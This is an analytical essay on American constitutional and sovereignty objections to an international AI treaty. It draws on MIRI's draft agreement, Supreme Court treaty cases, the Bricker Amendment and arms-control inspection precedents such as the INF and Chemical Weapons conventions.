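# American sovereignty objections and the design of an international AI agreement

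## What an international AI agreement would contain and what Americans object to

An international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence would be a treaty, or something close to one, in which governments promise to limit the AI systems that their companies and agencies build and let one another verify compliance. No such agreement exists. The drafts that researchers have written borrow heavily from arms control agreements, which use declared sites, numerical limits and inspections. Some Americans have long objected to commitments of this kind on sovereignty grounds, arguing that they take from Americans or their government a decision that should stay with them. This differs from objecting that a treaty is unwise or expensive, although the same person may raise both objections.

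How much sovereignty the United States would give up depends on the agreement's details. It would give up less by letting an inspector count chips in a warehouse than by letting an official forbid a company to train a model.

### The parts of one draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the danger of AI escaping human control, published a detailed draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains fifteen articles and a commentary on precedents. They want to stop anyone, anywhere, from building artificial superintelligence, for decades if necessary. They define it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is one far-reaching proposal, and they considered and rejected milder ones,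 such as licensing and a joint international project. They admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that the political will for it is missing. It is a useful example because it provokes nearly all of the American objections, including those that a milder agreement would avoid.

The agreement would mainly limit the size of training runs, the computations that set or adjust an AI model's internal parameters. Size is measured in arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). Parties would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Models that predate the agreement could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. These limits are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between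 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they could not train successors at anything close to the current scale.

A limit on computation also becomes less effective over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their proposed agreement would therefore also restrict research, including work on general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, and forbid parties to fund, teach or publish any research that its technical body classes as prohibited.

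Governments must know where the chips are to know who is training what. Each party would declare every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI data centers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach small firms and university laboratories but hardly any hobbyists. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a training run reaches 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about a week and 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, in about two years. An undeclared cluster just under the threshold could therefore do some training that should be monitored, but it would be too slow to be much use for breaking the ban. Parties would file a register of their clusters within 120 days and update it every 90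 days. Owners would keep their chips, though some with small clusters would have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely.

For a mid-sized training run, the developer's government would have to report the run in advance and open all the training code and data to supervised review. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would then both have to approve the run in writing. A company training such a model in Virginia would therefore need a Chinese official's signature as well as an American's, and the same would apply to a company in Hangzhou.

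Arms control treaties commonly provide for routine inspections, which are scheduled or periodic visits to sites that a country has declared. Some also allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site, declared or not, at the request of another party that suspects a violation. The MIRI draft goes beyond routine visits and provides for continuous monitoring of declared clusters, which may involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power readings and mechanisms for switching chips off remotely. In a challenge inspection under the draft, the host must open the site within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than twenty a year. The technical body could also ask for copies of a model during and after training, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and auditors from the two countries could sit inside selected organizations. The body would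 pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Both governments would also keep using their national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools that countries use to check on others.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily work, subject to either country's veto. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a council of fifteen members that approves challenge inspections by majority vote, so the United States could lose a vote on the inspection of its own sites. Neither text deserves close reading as law. The companion text is offered as an illustration and describes its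 writers as "not well-versed in international law".

The rules could change quickly. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Even full amendments take effect when the Council agrees, without another vote by national legislatures. The thirty-day power comes closest to delegation, which means giving an international body the power to make decisions that bind a country without its fresh consent. Amendments are a less clear case, because an American official on the Council will have consented to them, though without the Senate's consent.

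The MIRI draft has no national security exclusion, which in some agreements lets a party keep chosen sites, activities or information out of inspection altogether. Military and intelligence data centers would instead face more automated checks and give foreigners less physical access. This resembles managed access, the arms control term for rules that let a host hide or restrict sensitive things during an inspection while still showing that it complies. The remaining exemptions are mostly civilian. The technical body may authorize work on medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety testing, even above the 10^24 ceiling.

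Two other provisions limit sovereignty more directly than any inspection. A country may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that time it must hand over or disable its declared clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for these withdrawal terms. If there is credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence, any party may act to stop it, as a last resort by military strikes on data centers, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

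### Five families of objection

American arguments against commitments like these are much older than AI, and the best short guide to their modern form comes from an opponent, Peter Spiro, then a law professor at Hofstra University. *The New Sovereigntists* (Spiro, 2000) described a group of academics and policy analysts who had, in his view, made an old strain of anti-internationalism intellectually respectable. He was writing after the Senate had rejected the nuclear test ban treaty and while the United States was not a party to the treaties on land mines, the rights of the child and the international criminal court. The group wanted the United States to choose its commitments one at a time, not to isolate itself. Spiro mocked this as "international law a la carte," but the mockery proves little by itself, because a country can't meaningfully consent to a treaty unless it can also refuse.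 The group's arguments, and those a critic would bring against the MIRI draft, fall into five groups.

The oldest objection is that foreigners would make the decisions. Jeremy Rabkin, a political scientist then at Cornell, traced it to the American Revolution in *International Law vs. the American Constitution*, published in The National Interest. He argued that the colonists were revolting against law made elsewhere, since they had no seats in Parliament and so owed its statutes no obedience. He summarized the principle as "no legislature, no real law", while allowing that the founders accepted a law of nations for dealings between states. John Yoo, a Berkeley law professor whom Spiro quotes, objected to moving rulemaking to bodies that "lack American openness and accountability." In the later *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty*, Rabkin (2005) conceded that states have always been able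 to restrict themselves by treaty, even in matters of war, but questioned whether they can give an international authority the "exclusive and final" say on when the restriction applies. By that test, a fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is an ordinary treaty promise, and the hard cases are the foreign inspector's signature and the Director-General's thirty days.

Another objection is that foreign inspectors would enter American facilities. The judge and legal scholar Robert Bork argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends international inspectors into private plants, violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. There is also a broader objection about who may use force on American soil. Rabkin sees the original purpose of sovereignty as putting physical coercion "under constitutional control". That is hard to reconcile with giving a right of entry to an inspector who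 answers to an international body.

A third family of objections holds that the treaty outranks the Constitution. Rabkin warned in The National Interest that if Washington could hand Americans to an international tribunal without juries, the Constitution could change without the consent of three-quarters of the states. Other writers in Spiro's group made narrower claims. Curtis Bradley of the University of Virginia thought unconditional acceptance of human rights treaties would breach the limits on federal power over the states, and Yoo thought the chemical weapons treaty let an international body fill posts that only the American executive may fill. The same fear had already led to the Bricker Amendment, a serious attempt to amend the Constitution in the 1950s.

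The fourth objection is that citizens would lose freedom of speech, privacy or property. It overlaps with the second, because a search can intrude on both a person's privacy and the nation's sovereignty, but it would apply even if every inspector were American. Jack Goldsmith, then at the University of Chicago, worried that vague treaty promises could take on broader meanings later. He asked whether a bar on discrimination by "status" might come to cover weight or beauty. Spiro replied that "due process" was just as vague when the states ratified it. Goldsmith's complaint doesn't apply to the numerical limits in the MIRI draft, but it does apply to the research limits, because a technical body would decide later which papers a scientist may publish. On property, Scher and colleagues themselves suggest that the government might have to take chips by eminent domain and pay for them.

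The last objection is that an agreement would cost the country military or economic strength. John Bolton, then at the American Enterprise Institute and later ambassador to the United Nations, divided the field into "Americanists" and "Globalists". In *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?*, Bolton (2000) listed a loss of "policy flexibility and power" at home and abroad among the harms of the Globalists' treaties. Spiro describes and rejects a related argument, that Americans keep their word while others cheat, so every treaty puts the United States at a disadvantage. Spiro answered that most states obey most international law, and that nobody repeals the law of homicide because some people commit murder. This answer is weak for AI, because general compliance offers little protection if one undetected violation could decide a military contest or, in MIRI's view, end human life.

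Verification is the better answer to the fear of cheating, but an agreement that lets Americans see into Chinese data centers will also let Chinese officials see into American ones. Easing the fifth objection therefore tends to strengthen the second. A drafter who keeps inspectors out of American sites must expect to know less about sites in other countries.

### From signature to law

Under the Constitution, the president makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one if all hundred vote. The Senate may attach conditions to ratification, such as reservations, understandings and declarations, that limit what the United States accepts or specify how it interprets the text. The Senate used such conditions to keep human rights treaties from having direct effect in American courts. Without one, a treaty may be self-executing, meaning that courts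 can apply it without further action by Congress. A treaty that is not self-executing needs implementing legislation, a statute passed by both houses that gives its obligations domestic effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, for example, applied that treaty's obligations to the chemical industry. An AI agreement that bound private companies and punished violators would almost certainly need a similar statute, along with a national authority, the domestic agency that carries out a treaty and deals with the international body. Presidents can also avoid the two-thirds requirement by asking both houses for simple majorities, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement, though senators may resent this approach for arms control.

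An objection can therefore succeed in court if it is legally sound, or in the Senate if it moves votes, and it often does one without the other. Bork and Yoo both thought the chemical weapons treaty was unconstitutional, but the Senate consented to it in 1997. Two years later the Senate rejected the test ban treaty, though no court had found fault with it. Spiro blamed sovereigntism for that defeat, but senators also doubted that monitors could detect small tests, and it is impossible to tell from the vote which reason was decisive. Spiro was confident that economic pressure would make the United States comply with the treaties it refused. A quarter of a century later, it still has not joined the criminal court or the conventions on land mines and children, which suggests that a legally weak objection can have lasting political influence.

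The table gives the main objection to each feature; most features attract more than one.

| Feature | In the MIRI draft | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | The country loses strength |
| Limits on research | Ban on funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work | Citizens lose speech |
| Permits | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Foreigners decide |
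| Declared hardware | Register of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; some owners must move their chips | Citizens lose property |
| Inspection | Continuous monitoring of declared clusters; challenge inspections on 24 hours' notice | Foreigners enter |
| Information access | Review of code and data, copies of models, interviews with researchers | Citizens lose privacy, including trade secrets |
| Governing body | Council of the United States and China, acting by consensus | Foreigners decide |
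| Rule changes | Thirty-day emergency changes; amendments without a new Senate vote | Foreigners decide |
| Exemptions | Lighter checks on military sites, but no exclusion | The country loses strength |
| Legal force at home | Each party must ban and punish violations in its own law | The treaty outranks the Constitution |

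## Whether a treaty can override the Constitution

The claim that a treaty outranks the Constitution starts from the wording of Article VI. Its Supremacy Clause gives the status of "supreme Law of the Land" to the Constitution, federal laws made "in Pursuance thereof", and treaties made "under the Authority of the United States". The clause expressly requires laws, but not treaties, to conform to the Constitution.

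Brownell (1953), President Eisenhower's attorney general, explained to a Senate committee why the Supremacy Clause requires laws, but not treaties, to be made in pursuance of the Constitution. The framers wanted the clause to cover treaties that predated the Constitution, above all the 1783 peace with Britain, which several states were resisting. In Ware v. Hylton (1796), the Supreme Court held that the peace treaty overrode a Virginia wartime law cancelling debts to British creditors. The framers therefore meant treaties to prevail over state law. Whether treaties could also prevail over the Constitution became a serious political question only after Missouri v. Holland (1920), a case about a treaty protecting migratory birds.

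### From migratory birds to the United Nations

Congress passed a law in 1913 to protect migratory birds, and lower federal courts struck it down, holding that the Constitution gave Congress no power over wild game. The United States then signed a treaty on the subject with Britain, which was acting for Canada, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued Ray Holland, a federal game warden, to stop him from enforcing the law. In Missouri v. Holland (1920), the Supreme Court ruled against the state, seven to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, so was a law needed to carry it out. The ruling let Congress use a treaty to regulate something the lower courts had said it could not regulate on its own.

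Holmes also wrote that it was "open to question" whether the "authority of the United States" meant anything more than following the formal steps for making a treaty. Critics seized on this remark and paid less attention to his statement that the bird treaty did not violate any "prohibitory words" in the Constitution, which suggests that a treaty that did would be invalid.

The United Nations made the question more pressing, because its human rights program dealt with how governments treat their own citizens. In 1950 a California appeals court held that the UN Charter overrode a state law that kept Sei Fujii, a Japanese immigrant, from owning land. The California Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 1952, holding that the Charter's human rights articles were not self-executing and so did not override the state law. It still ruled for Fujii, under the Fourteenth Amendment.

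Frank Holman, a Seattle lawyer who became president of the American Bar Association in 1948, turned these worries into a campaign. *The Movement for the Bricker Amendment* (Dielman 1980) traces how his speeches and articles against "treaty law" drew in the association. Holman feared that a human rights covenant would bring racial equality and alter American "social patterns". He suggested that a white driver who killed a black child could face a genocide trial in The Hague. According to *TWE Remembers*, a history column from the Council on Foreign Relations, fear of forced desegregation was at the core of the campaign.

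The legal argument did not depend on that motive. In April 1952 John Foster Dulles, who would soon become secretary of state, told a bar association meeting that treaties could "cut right across" the Bill of Rights. Supporters of an amendment accepted the historical explanation of Article VI but doubted that future judges would follow it. Their doubt was reasonable in 1953. Brownell could quote many judges who had said that treaties must yield to the Constitution, but most of those remarks came from cases in which courts had upheld the treaty.

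### The Bricker Amendment

John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, began proposing constitutional amendments on treaties in 1951. In January 1953 he introduced Senate Joint Resolution 1 with 63 cosponsors. Together they made up exactly two-thirds of the Senate, which then had 96 members. The three most important versions of the amendment would have affected an AI agreement very differently.

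| Version | Main rules | Effect on an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bricker's resolution, January 1953 | No treaty may let a foreign power or international body supervise or control Americans' constitutional rights or domestic matters; every treaty needs an act of Congress to become internal law | Foreign permits and inspections at home would probably be unconstitutional |
| Judiciary Committee version, June 1953 | A treaty becomes internal law only through legislation that Congress could pass without it | Limits on private data centers would depend on Congress's ordinary powers |
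| George substitute, January 1954 | A treaty that conflicts with the Constitution has no force; agreements other than treaties need an act of Congress to become internal law | A treaty would be largely unaffected; a president's own agreement would need a statute |

The committee took its rule from Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah and the bar association. It became known as the "which clause" because it required legislation "which would be valid in the absence of treaty". A court would have had to ask whether Congress could have passed the law without the treaty. The 1918 bird law would have failed that test under the lower courts' view of congressional power.

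Brownell objected that many ordinary treaties would also fail under the "which clause." The United States often promised foreigners the right to inherit land or practice a trade in return for the same rights for Americans abroad. In Asakura v. Seattle (1924), a treaty with Japan protected a pawnbroker from a city ordinance. Congress had no general power over inheritance or local pawnshops, so under the clause the federal government could not have kept such promises without help from the states.

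Bricker's own version of the amendment went further, and Brownell tested it against the closest precedent for an AI agreement, a 1946 American proposal for an international agency that would own or manage dangerous atomic activities and inspect and license the rest. The Soviet Union had rejected that plan. Brownell told the senators that the plan's inspection system "clearly would conflict" with the amendment. The joint American and Chinese permits in the MIRI draft would conflict with it just as clearly.

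Eisenhower opposed the Bricker Amendment, but he would have supported a simple statement that no treaty can supersede the Constitution if it would "quiet fears", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his press conference of July 1, 1953. He would not accept a change in the separation of powers. Brownell distrusted even the simple statement, because courts tend to assume that an amendment changes something. A judge might read a ban on abridging any constitutional "right" as protecting the powers that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, and the amendment would then overturn Missouri v. Holland by accident.

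The decisive votes came in late February 1954. Bricker moved to restore much of his original text and lost, 42 to 50. The Senate then voted 61 to 30 to adopt a substitute by Walter George, a Georgia Democrat, in place of a weakened Republican version. On final passage the George text failed, 60 to 31, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The Council on Foreign Relations credits the outcome to Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader, who had encouraged George's proposal so that Democrats could vote for a milder text, and then arranged for a few of them to switch.

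Histories often exaggerate the support for restricting treaties by saying that the Bricker Amendment failed by one vote. The version that came that close, the George text, had no "which clause", so it would have left Missouri v. Holland alone and allowed self-executing treaties to continue. Its main target was executive agreements, which the president makes without the Senate. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, at Berlin* (1954), a confidential cable, the State Department's lawyers objected that even wartime arrangements for Canadian troops to cross American territory would need an act of Congress.

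Bricker's side still won some of what it wanted. Dulles promised in April 1953 that the administration would not join the UN's human rights covenants, and Dielman counts the shelving of the Genocide Convention among the movement's successes. The Senate did not consent to that convention until 1986.

### Reid, Medellín and Bond

The Supreme Court answered Dulles's warning in Reid v. Covert (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an air base in England. A court-martial convicted her without a jury, under an agreement that let American military courts try such cases. The Court held that the military could not try her this way. Justice Hugo Black wrote for four justices that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's restraints. Two other justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Black gave the same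 history of Article VI as Brownell and distinguished Missouri v. Holland because the bird treaty had violated no specific prohibition. Reid therefore protects individual rights without limiting federal power over the states.

Medellín v. Texas (2008) instead concerned whether a treaty obligation binds American courts at all. A treaty required Texas police to tell José Medellín, a Mexican citizen arrested for murder, that he could contact his consulate, but they did not. A Texas court sentenced him to death. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which ordered a review of his case and those of fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply, but the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused.

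The Supreme Court (2008) sided with Texas. It held that a treaty is binding domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute to implement it, or if the treaty conveys an intention to be self-executing and the United States ratified it on that basis. The justices looked for this intention in the treaty's language. They also held that Bush's memorandum could not substitute for a statute. If an AI agreement were not self-executing and Congress had not implemented it, a president could not use it to order a state to comply, and probably could not use it to order a company to comply either.

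In the last of the three cases, the treaty did have a statute behind it. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to reverse her conviction. Six of them held only that the law did not cover such a local crime, which left *Missouri v. Holland* in place. According to *Bond's Breaches*, the majority reasoned that Congress had not indicated clearly enough that it meant to intrude on the states' police power.

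The other three justices would have gone further. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, counts two votes for limiting Congress's power to implement treaties and three for limits on the treaty power that courts could enforce. Antonin Scalia, joined by Clarence Thomas, argued that Congress may help the president make treaties, but that a treaty gives Congress no new power to carry it out. An implementing statute would need some other constitutional basis, roughly as the Bricker Amendment's "which clause" would have required. According to Blackman (2014), in *Thomas on the Treaty Power in Bond*, Thomas, joined by Scalia and Samuel Alito, would have confined treaties to what he called matters of international intercourse.

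Scholars disagree about Scalia's argument. Rosenkranz (2014) calls Scalia's opinion in *Bond v. United States* a "masterpiece" and wants the Court to overrule *Missouri v. Holland*. David Golove and Marty Lederman, writing for Just Security, reply that the argument conflicts with a unanimous 1901 decision and would cast doubt on a large part of the United States Code. They also argue persuasively that a government is an unreliable partner if it can make promises by treaty but can't carry them out, a problem the framers had seen under the Articles of Confederation. Scalia and three members of the majority have since left the Court, so the votes in *Bond* are a poor guide to how it would rule now.

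An AI agreement would probably satisfy Thomas's test. He wanted to keep treaties out of purely domestic affairs, and a mutual limit on a technology with military uses is close to traditional arms control. The result under Scalia's test would depend on whether Congress could regulate AI without a treaty.

### Three claims that people run together

Opponents of treaties often claim that treaties can violate the Bill of Rights, widen federal power over the states, and change domestic law without the House of Representatives. Courts have rejected the claim about the Bill of Rights and left the one about the states partly open. The claim about the House is true of self-executing treaties.

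After Reid, a ban on publishing AI research would face the same First Amendment challenge whether it came from a treaty or a statute. The amendment's wording, "Congress shall make no law", would not help the government because, as Brownell showed, courts also apply it to the president, federal agencies and judges. He also cited an 1857 decision, Brown v. Duchesne, for the rule that a treaty cannot take private property without compensation, so the government would have to pay for any chips it seized. The Fourth Amendment would also limit searches by foreign inspectors.

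The main danger is that the Constitution could prevent the United States from carrying out the agreement. If a court struck down the research ban, Americans would keep their rights, but the United States would break its promise to the other parties. Those parties have as much reason as any American senator to want the constitutional problems solved before the agreement takes effect.

**Power over the states.** Congress can already regulate commerce among the states, and since 1920 the Supreme Court has read that power broadly. In Gonzales v. Raich (2005), it allowed Congress to ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole affected the national market. Data centers are a much easier case, since their owners buy expensive chips, usually from another state or country, and sell computing services nationwide. Congress could almost certainly register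 large clusters, license training runs and cap their size without a treaty, so it would have very little need to rely on Missouri v. Holland.

The harder cases involve activity that may not be commercial. In United States v. Lopez (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun was not an economic activity. A university might argue the same about an unpaid experiment on chips it already owned. The argument would probably fail, since the experiment could produce a valuable model. Congress could also strengthen its position by limiting the law to chips that had crossed state or national borders. Teaching or sharing a training method for free is further from commerce, but the First Amendment would be the larger obstacle to restricting it.

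Congress should still state the commercial basis in the statute. The treaty question became important in Bond partly because prosecutors had told the trial court they were not relying on the commerce power. Congress should also name the facilities and activities it means to cover, since the majority in Bond refused to assume that a treaty statute reached local conduct.

A separate rule bars Congress from commandeering state and local officials. In Printz v. United States (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. The Court has not decided whether a treaty could get around this rule, and a careful drafter would assume that it could not. Federal employees would therefore have to inspect data centers and keep the register, though the federal government could pay states that volunteered to help. Other countries would lose almost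 nothing from this arrangement. The rules would still apply to state universities, because Congress may generally regulate a state that owns a computer cluster in the same way as a private owner.

A self-executing treaty overrides state laws that conflict with it, as the pawnbroker's case showed, and so does a valid federal statute. Under Medellín, a treaty that is not self-executing does not override state law by itself. A federal ceiling would displace a state law guaranteeing residents a right to train models of any size, but not one requiring safety tests, since a company could obey both. Congress could say in the statute that such testing laws remain in force, and other parties would have no reason to object to stricter American rules. The agreement does not need to abolish all state AI laws, and using it to do so would give states a real grievance.

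A self-executing treaty bypasses the House. It has the same rank as a statute, so the later of the two prevails if they conflict. Brownell defended self-executing commercial treaties, but he noted that treaties requiring criminal penalties or spending depend on legislation by both houses. An AI agreement would require both penalties and spending, so it would need such legislation.

Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in Foster v. Neilson (1829) that when a treaty promises a future act, it "addresses itself to the political, not the judicial department". An American court would probably read the MIRI draft this way, since it leaves each party to ban and punish violations through its own laws. A sentence saying that no person may train a model above 10^24 FLOP would be riskier, because a judge might apply it directly in a civil case. The House would at least get to vote on the penalties and the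 budget.

### Drafting answers and their costs

The simplest answer is to declare that the agreement is not self-executing. According to Brownell, negotiators can write this declaration into the treaty, or the Senate can make it a condition of its consent. Putting it in the treaty is clearer, because after Medellín judges look first at the text, but a Senate condition is easier to obtain because the other parties need not reopen the negotiations.

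Other countries would lose the help of American courts. Those courts did not stop Texas from executing Medellín, a Mexican national, in August 2008, although the United States was still obliged to review his case. Under an AI agreement, an American company could lawfully exceed the training limit if Congress had not passed a statute against it. China could complain to Washington or withdraw, but it could not get an American judge to stop the training run. The loss would be much smaller with a statute in force, because federal prosecutors and courts could enforce the statute.

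Another answer is a clause stating that the Constitution prevails over the agreement. The Senate attached such a reservation to the Genocide Convention in 1986, saying that the convention required nothing that the Constitution prohibits "as interpreted by the United States". Since Reid, such a clause has almost no effect on domestic law. It may still win votes, and Eisenhower was willing to amend the Constitution to provide similar reassurance.

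Several European governments objected to the American reservation to the Genocide Convention because they could not tell which obligations the United States had accepted. A clause that lets a country judge its own obligations can also be used against that country. France had attached one to its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, and when it sued Norway over unpaid loans, Norway invoked the French clause and defeated the case in 1957. If the United States could refuse an inspection by citing its own reading of its Constitution, China could claim the same right under Chinese law.

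A narrower clause would weaken the agreement less. It could name the provisions that might raise a constitutional problem, such as those on searches, chip seizures and limits on publication, and require the United States to offer an equally effective substitute whenever it relied on the exception. The exception would not apply to the ceiling on training runs. Time's *A New Bricker Amendment* describes how a later proposal, which would have voided treaties that conflict with "any provision" of the Constitution, alarmed opponents because a court might read one provision in isolation. An AI clause would need similarly careful wording and should specify whether it covers only individual rights or also the powers of the states.

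The strongest answer is to pass the implementing legislation before ratification. The president would sign the agreement, and Congress would pass a statute to take effect when the agreement did. The Senate could consent before or after that vote, but the president would not complete ratification until the statute was enacted. This order would give the House a vote and let companies know their obligations in advance. If Congress based the statute on its commerce power, the law would also meet Scalia's test and, in substance, Bricker's "which" clause. Supporters could then tell senators that the agreement gave Congress no new power.

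Passing implementing legislation before ratifying a treaty avoids a gap in legal authority but can delay ratification. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. For those eighteen months, the government lacked the statute it needed to make private chemical plants file the declarations the treaty required. For the Genocide Convention, the Senate insisted that legislation come first. The United States avoided such a gap, but it did not ratify until November 1988, two years and nine months after the Senate's consent.

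A similar delay would be a serious problem for an AI agreement. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI assumes, a training run of fixed size would become about twenty times as effective over two years and nine months, so a ceiling negotiated at the start could be far too high by the time it took effect. Other countries would also have to accept that the House might narrow the agreement or block it. Negotiators could reduce the delay by drafting the statute alongside the agreement and having both sides observe a temporary limit in the meantime, though that limit would bind American companies only if they volunteered or an existing law covered them.

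None of these designs would stop a later Congress from repealing the statute or overriding the agreement in domestic law. A repeal would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to overcome a veto. Alfred Schweppe, who led the bar association's committee on the subject, complained in 1953 that this made it too hard for Americans to escape a treaty's effects at home. The same difficulty would give another country a reason to trust the American promise when deciding whether to shut down its own large training runs.

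## Foreign inspectors in American data centers

The Fourth Amendment applies to searches under a treaty, but it has not kept foreign inspectors out of the United States. Soviet officers began watching the gate of a private rocket plant in Utah in 1988, and inspectors from an international agency began entering American chemical plants in 2000. These inspectors could look, measure and report, but they could not decide whether an American company was allowed to start work. The MIRI draft would give Chinese inspectors that power.

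### The gate at Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It also let each country post up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history, the first Soviet team reached Magna, near Salt Lake City, on July 2, 1988. For up to 13 years, the inspectors could watch the gate day and night and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant.

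The Hercules Corporation had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile at Magna and was still making other rocket motors there. It put a two-mile double fence around the 185-acre site, and the government built a single exit road for any vehicle big enough to carry a Pershing stage. About 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors watched the vehicles leave but measured only missile stages and cargo above an agreed size, 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across. American escorts stayed with the inspectors and confirmed the measurements.

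Other Soviet teams made shorter visits to check declared missiles and equipment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), 70 Soviet inspectors took up positions at six sites in four western states in July 1988, including a General Dynamics plant in San Diego. The Federation of American Scientists says Americans escorted 270 foreign teams in the United States and at bases in western Europe.

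In 1988, Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted that the Soviets would send trained intelligence agents as inspectors, and he worried about the defense companies within the 31-mile radius where they could travel. By the time the last team left in May 2001, the inspectors could visit Utah's national parks with an escort, and Hatch was praising the value of verification, as the Deseret News' *Work done* reports. The arrangement ran its full 13 years, though Hatch's praise doesn't prove that nobody spied.

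In return, American inspectors lived outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. The plant assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled the banned SS-20's, so the Americans could X-ray departing railcars and, eight times a year, look inside a missile canister. In March 1990, during a dispute over the X-ray machine, Soviet officials moved three railcars out without letting the Americans scan them, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. The inspectors examined one open canister and checked the other cars by hand, but they could not stop the trains. Secretary of State James Baker protested, experts from both sides met at the plant, and the machine was working by the end of the month.

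Gate monitoring worked for the INF Treaty because a rocket motor is too large to hide in a car. A trained AI model fits on a pocket-sized drive or can be sent out over a network. Scher and colleagues think that measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside a data center would give some clues about its use. They would add cameras, monitoring devices on the chips and people inside to get reasonable assurance. Magna is therefore a good precedent for hosting a rival's inspectors, but inspectors at a data center would have to do much more than monitor the gate.

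### One visit to a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) offers a closer precedent, because its inspectors enter the facilities they inspect. They work for an international agency, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). At most private sites in the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security leads the visit. The bureau hosted its first inspection in May 2000 and had hosted 67 by February 2006, according to one of its publications. It reached 100 in late 2008, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) announced that no company had reported losing confidential business information. The bureau is not a neutral judge of its own program, and a company may never notice a theft. Still, the record gives little support to the fear that opening a plant to foreign inspectors means losing its secrets.

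The OPCW must give the American government at least 48 hours' notice before its inspectors reach a plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical, one that could go into a weapon but also has modest commercial uses. The bureau then tells the company and asks for its consent to the inspection. It also offers to help the staff prepare, which includes identifying trade secrets and gathering the records that support the company's declaration. If the company refuses entry, the government asks a federal magistrate judge for a warrant.

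The visit opens with a briefing that the company writes and presents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. American escorts then accompany the inspectors as they tour the production area and compare the company's records with its declaration. The inspectors may stay up to 96 hours. If they want a chemical sample, the owner decides who takes it, and usually a plant employee does while the inspectors watch. The inspectors give the Americans written preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing. A final report follows within ten days, and the government can attach comments before it goes to the head of the OPCW.

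According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, no country had faced a challenge inspection when the bulletin was written. The smooth American record therefore comes entirely from scheduled visits to companies that had already declared what they make.

### The Senate's terms

The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions to its consent to the convention. Several concern inspections, and of these, conditions 16, 18 and 28 are the most useful models for an AI agreement. Condition 28 requires a warrant whenever an owner refuses entry. For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue without evidence of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. This addressed the complaint by Robert Bork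 and others that the treaty would allow searches without warrants.

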